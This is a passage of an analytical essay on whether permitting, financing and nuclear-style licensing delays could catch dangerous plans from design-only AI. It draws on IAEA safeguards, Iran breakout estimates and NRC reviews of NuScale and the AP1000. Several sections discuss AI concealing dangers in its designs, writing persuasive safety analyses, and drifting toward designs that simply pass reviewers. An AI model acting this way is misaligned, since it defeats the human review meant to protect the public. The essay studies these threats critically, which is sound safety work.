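# Permits, Financing and Procurement as a Safety Buffer Against Dangerous AI-Generated Plans

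## Design-only AI and the steps between a plan and the world

A design-only AI is a system whose only output is designs, plans or scientific answers, which people must carry out. It might produce drawings for a bridge, the composition of an alloy or the structure of a new drug, but it cannot pour concrete, place an order or treat a patient. Before a plan can affect the world, somebody has to finance it, obtain permits, buy materials, build the thing, test it and start it up. These steps form the implementation chain, which takes years for a large physical project.

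AI safety researchers worry that a system much more capable than its users could produce something harmful, either by mistake or in pursuit of its own aims. A long implementation chain might guard against this. If a dangerous plan needs ten years to become a working machine, people have ten years to find the danger and cancel the project. The idea is appealing because the institutions already exist and nobody has to solve a hard computer science problem first. Whether it would work depends mostly on how regulators, lenders and builders behave, and on whether they keep taking as long as they do now.

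### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system of roughly this kind called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing, to check that the model considers nothing outside its sandbox. Most importantly, the model would never learn to model human beings. Today's large language models do not qualify, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing.

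The hope is that a system with no model of human psychology would be much worse at tricking people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a longer case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), using the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on made-up city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. If the system has learned what people approve of, a design may look good because it is good or only because it appeals to them, and the engineers will struggle to tell which because they have only their own judgement to go by. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. A good appearance is better evidence of a good design if the system knows about transit but nothing about the people judging its work.

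They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the engineers adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds, the process drifts towards designs that get past the reviewers. A licensing procedure that allows repeated resubmissions works in much the same way.

Hubinger also argues that leaving people out should make it easier to keep the system from forming goals, because a system that models agents, such as humans, is more likely to become agent-like itself. But Hubinger is lukewarm about STEM AI overall. A system is "outer aligned" if a version that did perfectly on its training objective would be one that people want. Hubinger expects STEM AI to fail this test, because the best possible solver of science problems would probably acquire goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gathering resources, and these would set it against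 people. The sandbox may also fail, because a model that works only on permitted subjects could still create another model that works on forbidden ones. Confining the system to technical problems also limits its uses, although Hubinger grants that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could be very valuable.

One objection to STEM AI, which applies to none of the other ten proposals, is that it could produce powerful technology, including technology that makes further AI easier to build, without matching progress on safety. Safety work requires thinking about what humans want, which STEM AI must not do.

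This assessment does not take implementation time into account. STEM AI is claimed to be safe because of what it does not know. A slow implementation chain might offer separate protection, which would apply equally to a design-only AI that knew a great deal about people. Design-only systems with that knowledge are more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It would understand human behaviour, including deception, so that it could help guard against other systems. The paper also notes that the leading companies are building agents instead. In practice, a design-only AI may well be a general-purpose model that a firm has chosen to use only for drawings and calculations.

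### From a design to a running plant

Suppose such a system produces a complete design for a small nuclear reactor that would cost less than any on the market, and an American energy company decides to build it. The times below are rough U.S. figures, and several steps overlap.

The company's engineers first have to turn the AI's output into a design they are willing to sign, with the safety analysis a regulator expects. This takes perhaps two to four years, and early investors decide whether to pay for it. Banks, shareholders and often a government loan office later decide whether to provide the much larger sums needed for construction. They usually want the main permits to be granted or expected soon, and the negotiations can last a year or two.

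The next step is to get permits. In the US, a civilian reactor needs a licence for construction and operation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency that can also order a running reactor to shut down. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of a major decision, such as a reactor licence, before they make it, but does not require them to reject a harmful project. The NRC's safety review of a new design has tended to take between eighteen months and four years, with the environmental review running alongside it. State and local authorities decide on water, land and electricity rates during the same period.

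Meanwhile, the company's buyers choose suppliers, and the suppliers decide whether they can make each part to specification. A large forging or an unusual fuel can take two to four years to arrive, so the company often orders such items before it has a licence. Contractors then build the plant while inspectors check welds and concrete. Construction takes from four years to more than ten. Finally, the operators test each system, load the fuel and raise the power in stages, over six months to a year or more.

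The reactor takes roughly eight to fifteen years to go from adoption of the plan to full power. Its lead time, the calendar time between the adoption of a plan and the point when it can do harm, is slightly shorter, because a reactor can do harm as soon as it contains fuel and starts a chain reaction.

A drug designed by the same AI would go through a different process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, requires evidence from human trials that the drug is safe and effective. Getting from the first trial to approval commonly takes six to ten years, but the drug can harm volunteers as soon as that trial starts.

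Some of these steps exist to catch dangers, while others only happen to slow things down. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) separates barriers designed to make an action require authorisation from "by-product constraints", which make a harmful activity slower or more expensive without anyone having intended it. An NRC licence is a designed barrier. It is a gate, a point that a plan cannot pass without someone's approval, and its reviewers are looking for accident risks. A lender's approval is also a gate, but the lender is looking for a bad loan. The queue for a forging is not a gate, because it delays a plan without requiring anyone to approve it.

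### The buffer argument

Set out in full, the argument that this delay protects people needs five premises.

1. Passage: the plan reaches the world only through these institutions.
2. Delay: passage through them takes a long time.
3. Notice: in that time people discover the danger.
4. Stopping: those who discover it can and will halt the plan.
5. Persistence: the lead time stays long enough as AI and regulatory reform speed things up.

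All five premises must hold for it to follow that people will stop a design-only AI's dangerous plans before they do harm. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, the protection would work in about 59 cases out of 100. Lead time is a safety buffer only if people can discover the danger early enough to stop the project, because halting it also takes time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this to stopping a car, where the stopping distance includes the distance traveled before the driver reacts.

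No author appears to have defended the whole argument in this form, but several defend parts of it, mostly Passage and Delay.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, the set of actions a system can carry out. Luuk argues that intelligence has little effect without control, and recommends keeping models in an advisory mode by default, which is close to making them design-only. The paper supports this argument with a simulation in which an agent improves its capabilities by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses but can't run each test any faster. Even an ideal agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they ran a hundred times faster.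 Luuk then added compulsory authorisation delays at ten of the hundred points in the search. With fast tests, these delays cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

This is decent support for Delay, within the limits of a stylised model. It doesn't support Notice, because an authorisation in the simulation only adds time, and no official reads the plan, finds a fault or refuses it. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital domains, where tests run at computer speed and there may be no physical gate. This exception is a serious problem for Passage, because if the design is a piece of software, a user can run it immediately.

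The case for Notice is weaker. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, gives two reasons for going slowly: as time passes, people learn about the risks, and they can prepare laws or technical remedies. But the learning is an assumption of the model. Whether a regulator reviewing a reactor design learns about its risks depends on how the regulator uses the time. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, emphasizes institutions more. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that people can keep very capable AI steerable the way they already manage large projects, through delegation, accountability and review. This argument is relevant to Notice and Stopping. However, Drexler's *The Platform* describes how AI could shorten production, transport, assembly and setup, which weakens the case for Persistence.

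Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) share the second half of that outlook in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that slow institutions have historically given societies a margin of error, and that advanced AI removes it by compressing timescales. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, hold that AI spreads slowly through the economy.

### Three kinds of dangerous plan

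Whether people notice a danger depends a good deal on how it got into the plan. The reactor could be dangerous because the AI made an honest design error while working on the stated task, such as misjudging how fast a coolant corrodes a pipe. A design-only AI may be prone to such errors, since it cannot run experiments and some of its proposals will be untested predictions. Luuk illustrates the gap between prediction and knowledge with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. However, engineers and regulators have more practice finding design errors than any other kind of danger. They know what the plant should do and can check whether it does.

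A plan can also work as intended and have a harmful side effect that nobody asked about. John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) imagines a user who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works, and the user shares the plans online. People later realise that the design is easy to turn into a weapon. The AI concealed nothing and would have answered truthfully if the user had thought to ask. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions, because the most valuable uses of AI are on problems where people do not know what to ask.

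The scenario is evidence against Passage and Stopping as well as Notice. Passage fails because a garage project largely bypasses the institutions, and Stopping fails because nobody can recall plans that are already online. One reader replied that, even with a design, a would-be weapon maker still has to procure the materials and hide the work, which is a small version of the buffer argument. The reply is fair for the garage, but it does not help when a question about a licensed plant goes unasked, because procurement there is routine and nobody is hiding anything.

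The remaining possibility is that the system has concealed the danger. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, holds that a strategically aware system can choose its outputs to deceive the people who read them. It adds that an AI whose plan people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that field. The second claim doesn't depend on deceit, and if it is right, it threatens Notice for all three kinds of plan. But it concerns reading a plan, and an implementation chain also lets people build part of the design and watch it run. Concealment is worse for the buffer because a deceptive system could take those tests into account.

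A milder form of concealment may not require scheming. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, points out that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, so it favours outputs that steer their readers. A design-only AI trained this way might learn to write safety analyses that reviewers find convincing, which is the problem Kumar and Garrabrant raised about the transit system.

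Hubinger's STEM AI would guard against only some of these plans. Its ignorance of people makes concealment harder but does nothing to prevent unintentional errors. It may also make unrequested side effects more likely, because the system cannot tell what people would mind. Wentworth, in contrast to Hubinger, argues that the more complicated the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what humans want.

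Any of the three kinds can involve a hidden danger, meaning a harmful property that ordinary examination and testing would not reveal before operation. The corroding pipe is an example if the corrosion takes twelve years to matter and the longest test lasts two years.

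## When a delay works as a safety buffer

A three-year delay in building the reactor could expose the corroding pipe if engineers spent that time pumping hot coolant through a sample of it, because they might notice the wall getting thinner. If the company spent those years just waiting for a forging, the pipe would sit dry in a warehouse and still fail in its twelfth year of service.

A safety buffer is lead time in which people can discover a danger early enough to stop it. A month of delay counts towards the buffer only if someone is doing work that month that could reveal the danger, and enough time would remain after the discovery to halt the project. If halting takes six months, inspections in the last six months before start-up come too late to add to the buffer.

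The size of the buffer therefore depends on the danger as well as the project. A two-year licensing review may be a good buffer against an undersized pump, because an engineer can find the mistake with a calculation, but it is no buffer against a kind of corrosion that nobody has data on.

### Waiting, examination and observation

Lead time consists of waiting, examination and observation. During waiting time, nobody examines the plan or tests anything, as when the reactor company's order sits in a forge's queue or lawyers argue over the terms of a loan. During examination time, qualified people study the plan, as when a regulator's engineers recalculate how hot the fuel would get if a coolant pipe broke. During observation time, people run a prototype, trial or partial build, which can reveal faults. For example, they might run the main pump at full pressure for a thousand hours.

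Official timetables don't separate the time spent examining a plan from the time spent waiting. A thirty-month review may include only a few months of study, because staff are working on other cases and the applicant takes weeks to answer each question. Construction can look like one long wait, but it gives inspectors many chances to find bad welds. Examination and waiting also overlap, since engineers can test a valve while a forging is still waiting to be made. Whether a delay helps catch a particular danger depends on whether somebody is examining the part of the plan that contains it.

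Waiting has some value, because in the meantime a pipe of the same alloy may leak at another plant, or a university laboratory may publish a paper on the alloy. But this helps the company only if someone sees the news and connects it with the design. Such luck is least likely for a really new design, because no similar plant is running.

### Conversion time and detection time

Nuclear safeguards are the closest thing to a worked-out version of this idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its inspectors cannot watch every site all the time, so how often they visit each one depends on how quickly a government could turn diverted material into a bomb.

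The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines conversion time as the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. Its estimates of this time are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the government already has every building and machine it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time it takes to transport the material and assemble the device.

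The same edition defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, for example the time from the diversion of nuclear material until the government has it in weapon-ready form. The agency uses this estimate to plan how often to inspect. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary had instead set a deadline for inspectors, defining detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection.

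The 2001 edition also gave timeliness goals, the target detection times for each type of material. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the physicist Thomas Cochran compared these goals with the conversion times, which are the same in the current glossary. Highly enriched uranium here means uranium that is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
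|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency could accept longer goals in a country where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The current glossary also describes targets that planners set for each country, such as a required probability of detecting, within a given period, the diversion of enough material for one bomb.

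Cochran thought seven to ten days was reasonable for metal. By Cochran's reckoning, workers at Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. Cochran called three weeks for compounds "unnecessarily generous", and argued that a country with a declared plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel would not need the months in the third row, because it could divert plutonium that the plant had already separated. A goal of one month for metal and compounds is then hard to understand, because a government could finish its bomb parts before the inspectors were due to notice anything. Cochran's more serious complaint is that even perfect detection would come too late. A week or a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Because reacting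 takes longer than building the bomb, the lead time and the chance of detection do not provide a buffer.

Safeguards planners assume the fastest path, and their approach is worth copying. The eight to fifteen years in the reactor example is a typical figure, but a cautious estimate of the buffer would start from the fastest build a determined company could manage if it had already ordered its parts and had a friendly regulator.

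### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Breakout time applies the same reasoning to one country. It usually means the time the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and it became the main yardstick for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time before an interim deal in 2013 at two to three months. Iran then had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90%, the level for weapons. The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, the stockpile at 300 kilograms and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at 5,060. These limits lengthened the breakout time to about twelve months. Supporters of the deal defended those months as a buffer in which other governments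 could respond.

The negotiators had deliberately secured lead time and combined it with closer inspection, but the lead time did not last. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites American estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Going back to the old limits would have lengthened the time again, but not to a full year, because Iran had gained experience with better centrifuges. This casts doubt on the premise of Persistence, because lead time that exists only while people do not know how to do something quickly is hard to restore once they have learned.

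Breakout time also leaves out much of the work of making a weapon. After enriching the uranium, Iran would still have to turn it into metal, build a warhead and fit it to a missile. Former American officials have said that making the weapon could take about a year, although some of that work could be done during enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that these steps are easier to hide and their progress is harder to measure. They add lead time but comparatively little buffer, which may be one reason negotiators concentrated on the enrichment that inspectors could watch. Even for enrichment, the estimate failed on Passage because it covered only declared sites, and American officials had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

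Events since then show that time can pass without any examination. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants, and Iran had still not let inspectors back into them on 19 November 2026, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors visit. American and Iranian officials say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Still, inspectors have spent the seventeen months since the bombing waiting for access to all of these sites.

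### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for. A "significant quantity", the amount from which a government might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The agency's analysts map how a government could get that much. They also list likely tricks, such as false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

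A clear target lets inspectors improve their methods without needing more time. In 1995 they began swabbing surfaces in enrichment plants and analysing the particles, because a plant that makes weapons-grade uranium almost inevitably leaves traces of it. Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, says the technique dramatically improved confidence in catching this kind of cheating.

Someone reviewing an AI-generated reactor design has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms to look for. The danger might be in a pipe, in the control software, or in something that another person could do with the plant's by-products. Nobody thought to ask the question that would have revealed the danger of Wentworth's fusion generator, and a longer review does not make anybody think of it. Even a known target can be hard to detect. Cochran calculates that a small plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel could lose track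 of half to one significant quantity a year through ordinary measurement error, so a government could steal that much without the records looking wrong. If inspectors can miss a bomb's worth of plutonium when they are looking for it, reviewers can easily miss a danger that nobody has described.

In one respect, the reviewers have an easier job than inspectors, who must first find out that a diversion has taken place. The reviewers already know that a licensed reactor is being built, because the company has applied for permission and handed over its drawings. For most licensed projects, the difficulty is recognising the danger in a plan that reviewers can already see.

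### A formula with invented numbers

A small formula can illustrate how these quantities interact. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any published model.

P = d × (1 − exp(−λ f (T − R))) × s

P is the probability that people discover a dangerous plan and stop it before it does harm. T is the lead time in months and R is the time needed to react, so only discoveries in the first T − R months are early enough. f is the share of the time spent on examination rather than waiting. The discovery rate λ (lambda) is roughly the chance of finding the danger in each month of examination, if examination can find it. The middle part of the formula is the probability of at least one discovery in time. The other two terms, d and s, limit the result. d is the chance that the danger is discoverable at all, and s is the power to stop, measured here as the chance that a discovery leads to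 a halt. If R is longer than T, as in Cochran's example, P is zero.

In a four-year project with T = 48 and f = 0.25, reviewers study the plan for a total of twelve months. Reacting takes six months, which leaves 42 months to find a danger, including 10.5 months of study. With λ = 0.1, the reviewers have about a 65% chance of finding a discoverable danger in that time. If d = 0.6 and the power to stop is fairly strong, at s = 0.8, P is 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.31, so more than two-thirds of dangerous plans would still get through.

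| Case | T (months) | f | d | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 48 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Lead time halved, study and waiting cut equally | 24 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Lead time halved by removing only waiting | 24 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Lead time doubled, study and waiting doubled equally | 96 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Same lead time, twice as much study | 48 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Danger that is hard to discover | 48 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

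Halving every lead time removes almost half of the protection. The time left for useful study falls by more than half, from 10.5 months to 4.5, because the time needed to react stays at six months. If projects move faster, the process for stopping them must also become faster.

If the company halves the lead time by removing queues and idle months, P falls only from 0.31 to 0.28, because reviewers still study the plan for twelve months. It falls slightly because the final six months, when a discovery is too late, now contain three months of study instead of one and a half. Readers can therefore learn very little about safety from a news report that some approval now takes two years instead of four, unless they know whether the time removed was study or waiting. Similarly, doubling the amount of study within four years protects people nearly as well as stretching the whole project to eight.

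For the hard-to-discover danger, with d = 0.1 and s = 0.8, P can never exceed 0.08, however long the reviewers study the plan. A better test, like the inspectors' swabs, would help more than extra time. A plan designed to conceal its danger would lower d further.

The worst of the formula's weak assumptions is probably that the discovery rate is constant. Reviewers tend to find the easy faults first, so the rate falls over time. Suppose that half of the discoverable dangers have a rate of 0.19 per month and the other half only 0.01, so that the average is still 0.1. The starting case then gives 0.23 instead of 0.31, and doubling the lead time raises it only to 0.29 instead of 0.43. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes long delays look better than they are. The formula could also err in the other direction, because it leaves out observation time, and a prototype can quickly reveal faults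 that a long review missed.

The formula also treats d, λ and s as independent of each other, but a danger that is hard to discover is often hard to prove too, and a company can dispute weak evidence for years. Suppose that half of all dangerous plans have obvious faults, with d = 0.9 and s = 1, and half have obscure ones, with d = 0.3 and s = 0.6. The averages of d and s are the same as before, but P is now 0.59 for the obvious faults and 0.12 for the obscure ones. The average P rises slightly, to 0.35, but the obscure faults are the ones that people worry about with a system more capable than its users.

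### Stopping gets harder as people learn more

The formula also assumes that s stays constant from year to year, which is unrealistic for any large construction project because the owners become more committed as they spend.

Suppose a plant costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $12 billion when finished. Cancelling it before construction gives up a gain of $2 billion, so a sensible owner would cancel if the expected loss from the danger exceeded $2 billion. Once the owner has spent $8 billion that nobody can recover, finishing the plant costs only $2 billion more and still produces something worth $12 billion. Cancelling then gives up $10 billion, so the same owner would need to expect five times as much harm before stopping, even without any irrational attachment to past spending. The threshold is presumably higher still where managers and politicians have staked their reputations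 on the plant. Courts and agencies can sometimes force a halt against the owner's wishes, but they may also hesitate to scrap a nearly finished plant.

In the starting case, if s falls steadily from 0.8 at the beginning to 0.2 at the last moment when a discovery could help, P drops from 0.31 to about 0.22. Late discoveries still happen, but fewer of them have any effect.

David Collingridge described a broader version of this problem, the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing about them and being able to change the technology. These two conditions correspond closely to the premises of Notice and Stopping, but they rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can easily change the technology but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words, "control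 has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the effects of leaded petrol or air pollution. Decades later the effects were obvious, but whole societies had arranged themselves around driving.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes early ignorance of a new technology's effects partly to the fact that the technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build it, use it and scale it up. People therefore learn about the effects through the same steps that commit them to the technology. This is also true of a single reactor, because the most informative test is to run the finished plant, and by then the owner has paid for nearly all of it.

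Collingridge also tried to identify which technologies are hardest to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists the warning signs: long lead time, large unit size, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power was one of the main case studies. The buffer argument counts long lead time as a protection, but it can be both a protection and a warning sign. A long lead time gives people longer to find a mistake before the first plant starts, but if they miss it, a replacement takes just as long to build, and in the meantime a country may depend on the faulty plants for its electricity.

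Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. For the reactor company, this could mean building a small test loop before ordering the large forgings, or running one plant for several years before building twenty. Stopping would then still be easy when the most useful evidence arrived. Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people who cannot predict a technology's effects cannot decide how much to pay for the ability to correct it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have set a sensible budget for monitoring air pollution from cars.

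Croy answers that complete ignorance is rare. Many technologies, perhaps most, fall between the car of 1908 and a technology that everybody understands. An electric car in 1990, for example, was much easier to predict than the first petrol cars had been. This seems right. If a design-only AI proposes a cheaper version of a familiar reactor, engineers can use decades of operating experience to decide what to test before the expensive commitments begin. If it proposes a machine based on physics nobody has used before, their situation is much closer to the one in 1908, and their best information is likely to come late, when stopping costs the most.

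## What expert examination finds: nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing should be a favourable case for the premise of Notice, because the reviewers are specialists who can draw on decades of operating experience and can refuse a licence. If long expert study rarely finds dangerous faults in reactors, it is unlikely to do better with less familiar kinds of plan. The American record is mixed. Reviewers caught serious faults in two well-known designs, one of them very late. At a third plant, the fault received almost no licence review because the owner did not need advance permission for most of the change.

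### The steps of a review

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States usually talks to the NRC's staff well before it applies. The application describes the design and analyses what would happen in a long list of accidents. The staff first decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and if it isn't, the company has to supply more. NuScale Power, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, finished submitting its second design in December 2022, but the NRC did not accept it for review until July 2023.

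Specialists then divide the application by subject. They send the company written questions, audit its internal calculations, and run some calculations of their own. They write their conclusions in a safety evaluation, first listing open items and later closing them.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) examines the design separately. It has up to fifteen members, whom the American Nuclear Society describes as recognised experts from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. Congress gave the committee its legal role in 1957 so that someone outside the regulator's staff would review each new reactor. It advises the NRC's commissioners but cannot refuse a licence.

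People with a stake in the outcome, such as neighbours of the site, can ask a panel of judges for a hearing on specific objections. The commissioners then decide on the application, which can follow one of two routes. On the first, they grant a construction permit for a preliminary design, and the company applies for an operating licence later, usually while it is building. On the second, the NRC certifies a standard design, and each customer then obtains a combined licence to build and run it at a particular site. On both routes, NRC inspectors check the work during construction, and the owner must show that the finished plant matches the design.

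### How long the reviews take

The table gives the time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to the end of the staff's safety review. Kairos Power and TerraPower are American companies developing reactors cooled by molten salt and liquid sodium, respectively.

| Review | Accepted | Staff finished | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale, first design | March 2017 | August 2020 | 41 months |
| Kairos, Hermes test reactor (construction permit) | November 2021 | June 2023 | 18 months |
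| NuScale, second design | July 2023 | May 2025 | 22 months |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer plant (construction permit) | May 2024 | December 2025 | 18 months |

Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished TerraPower's review in less than the 27 months it had planned, and it approved NuScale's second design two months ahead of schedule. But the reviews in the table are not directly comparable. NuScale's second design was a more powerful version of the first, so the staff already knew most of it. The Kairos and TerraPower reviews covered only construction permits, which require a company to submit much less detail.

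These dates are also a poor measure of how much examination took place, and hours worked would be a better one. The first NuScale application ran to 12,000 pages, and the company supplied more than two million further pages for audits, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. NuScale has said that it spent over two million hours preparing the application. The NRC's own hours are harder to establish. In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the staff admit that they gave NuScale no estimate of hours, overran their internal estimates, and had not routinely set or managed such estimates in earlier reviews.

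Some of the 41 months was clearly waiting. The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer each question within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60, and then met that limit about 70% of the time. The company had also applied before it finished the required piping design, and while it was still testing the valves of the emergency cooling system. Those tests led to numerous design changes during the review. The staff saw this as an inefficiency that future applicants should avoid, which is fair for scheduling. But the review period also gave time for equipment tests to reveal faults that nobody had found on paper.

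The regulation certifying NuScale's design came in January 2023, more than two years after the staff had finished its review. A reform could remove most of that wait with little loss of protection.

### NuScale's boron problem

The water in NuScale's reactor cools the fuel and carries boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction shut down. In some accidents, the water boils in the core, leaving most of the boron behind, and the steam condenses elsewhere into nearly pure water. Some of this water collects in the downcomer, the space through which cooler water returns to the bottom of the core. If it entered the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

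NuScale originally stated that there was no credible way for this to happen. NRC staff challenged the statement in a written question and, in October 2019, audited the company's boron calculations at its offices. At meetings in February 2020, about 35 months into the review, the ACRS raised the problem of dilution in the downcomer. On 27 February, NuScale recorded the error in an internal report on what had gone wrong, as the NRC later confirmed. The staff were therefore already working on part of the problem, but the committee forced the company to deal with the rest.

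In *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, NRC reviewer Lu (2020) traced the mistake to a table in which NuScale's experts had listed and ranked the physical effects that might matter in an accident. They did not deal properly with boron dilution there, so they also left it out when they classified accidents, calculated risks and analysed the core. By the time they corrected the table, they had built the rest of the analysis around the original version. This is the closest parallel in the licensing record to the unasked question in Wentworth's fusion story. Reviewers start from the applicant's account of what could go wrong, and an omission there can remain undetected even when hundreds of later calculations are correct. If a design-only AI had written the table, the reviewers would have started from the AI's account.

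NuScale responded by adding holes to the riser, the tube above the core, to mix the water, and by changing the settings that start emergency cooling. These changes worked for the period before emergency cooling begins. Once it begins, however, the water level falls below the holes, and the downcomer can become dangerously dilute within a few hours. In June the ACRS wrote that it "cannot reach a final conclusion on the safety of the NuScale design", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

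In a July 2020 paper supporting a formal dissent from the staff's approval, Lu argued that operators trying to recover from an accident could push the dilute water into the core by switching on other pumps. Lu put the risk of core damage at between one in 30,000 and one in three million a year. To calculate this, Lu multiplied the frequency of emergency cooling (at least once in a thousand years) by the fraction of the fuel cycle with enough boron for dilution to matter (one third) and the chance of an operator error (between one in a hundred and one in a thousand). If emergency cooling starts once in a thousand years, the risk is at most one in 300,000 a year, so the top of Lu's range must be based on more frequent emergency cooling.

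Lu's supervisor disagreed, arguing that restarting the pumps did not belong in the standard accident analysis because it would take several deliberate steps and the plant's procedures would not tell operators to do it when it was unsafe. The agency's research office had also looked at the worst cases and thought the circumstances needed to produce them were highly unlikely. Greentech Media quotes a similar defence from NuScale, which called the analysis behind the concern extremely conservative.

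ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), dated 29 July, recommended approval. It found reasonable assurance that companies could build and run the reactor without undue risk, but left the recovery procedure and several other questions for the first customer's licence application. The staff finished their review a month later, within the planned 42 months. In October, one committee member, March-Leuba (2020), described three scenarios in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* that neither the company nor the staff had fully analysed, and advised against issuing any combined licence until somebody had. Nobody has built this version of the reactor, and its first customer, a group of Utah utilities, abandoned the project in 2023.

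If the review had followed the same order of work but stopped after 18 or 24 months, it would have ended before the ACRS raised the problem. Experts did not necessarily need 35 months to see it, though. It was obvious to the committee once its members stopped reading chapter by chapter and studied a few subjects that cut across the whole design, which the schedule left until near the end. The staff had split the work among separate branches, and they concede in *Lessons Learned* that reviewers did not always know how their part affected the safety of the whole. A well-organised review might have found the fault in its first year. A faster review would probably have cut into the six months after February 2020, when NuScale changed the design and the staff checked the changes, and even those six months were too few to settle the matter.

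### The AP1000 shield building

The AP1000 is a large reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. The NRC certified it in 2006, and in May 2007 Westinghouse applied to amend the design. One change was to the shield building, a wall about three feet thick around the reactor's steel containment. The building protects the reactor from severe weather, blocks radiation and holds up a large tank of water for emergency cooling (World Nuclear News, *More shield work on AP1000*, 2009). If it failed in an earthquake, the plant could lose its outer protection and a source of cooling water at the same time.

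NRC staff found the fault. They began questioning Westinghouse about the building in October 2008, seventeen months after the application. A year later they ended their review of the building as proposed and told the company it had to change the design and test it. Westinghouse had relied partly on analysis that the staff did not accept as proof that the wall could carry the required loads.

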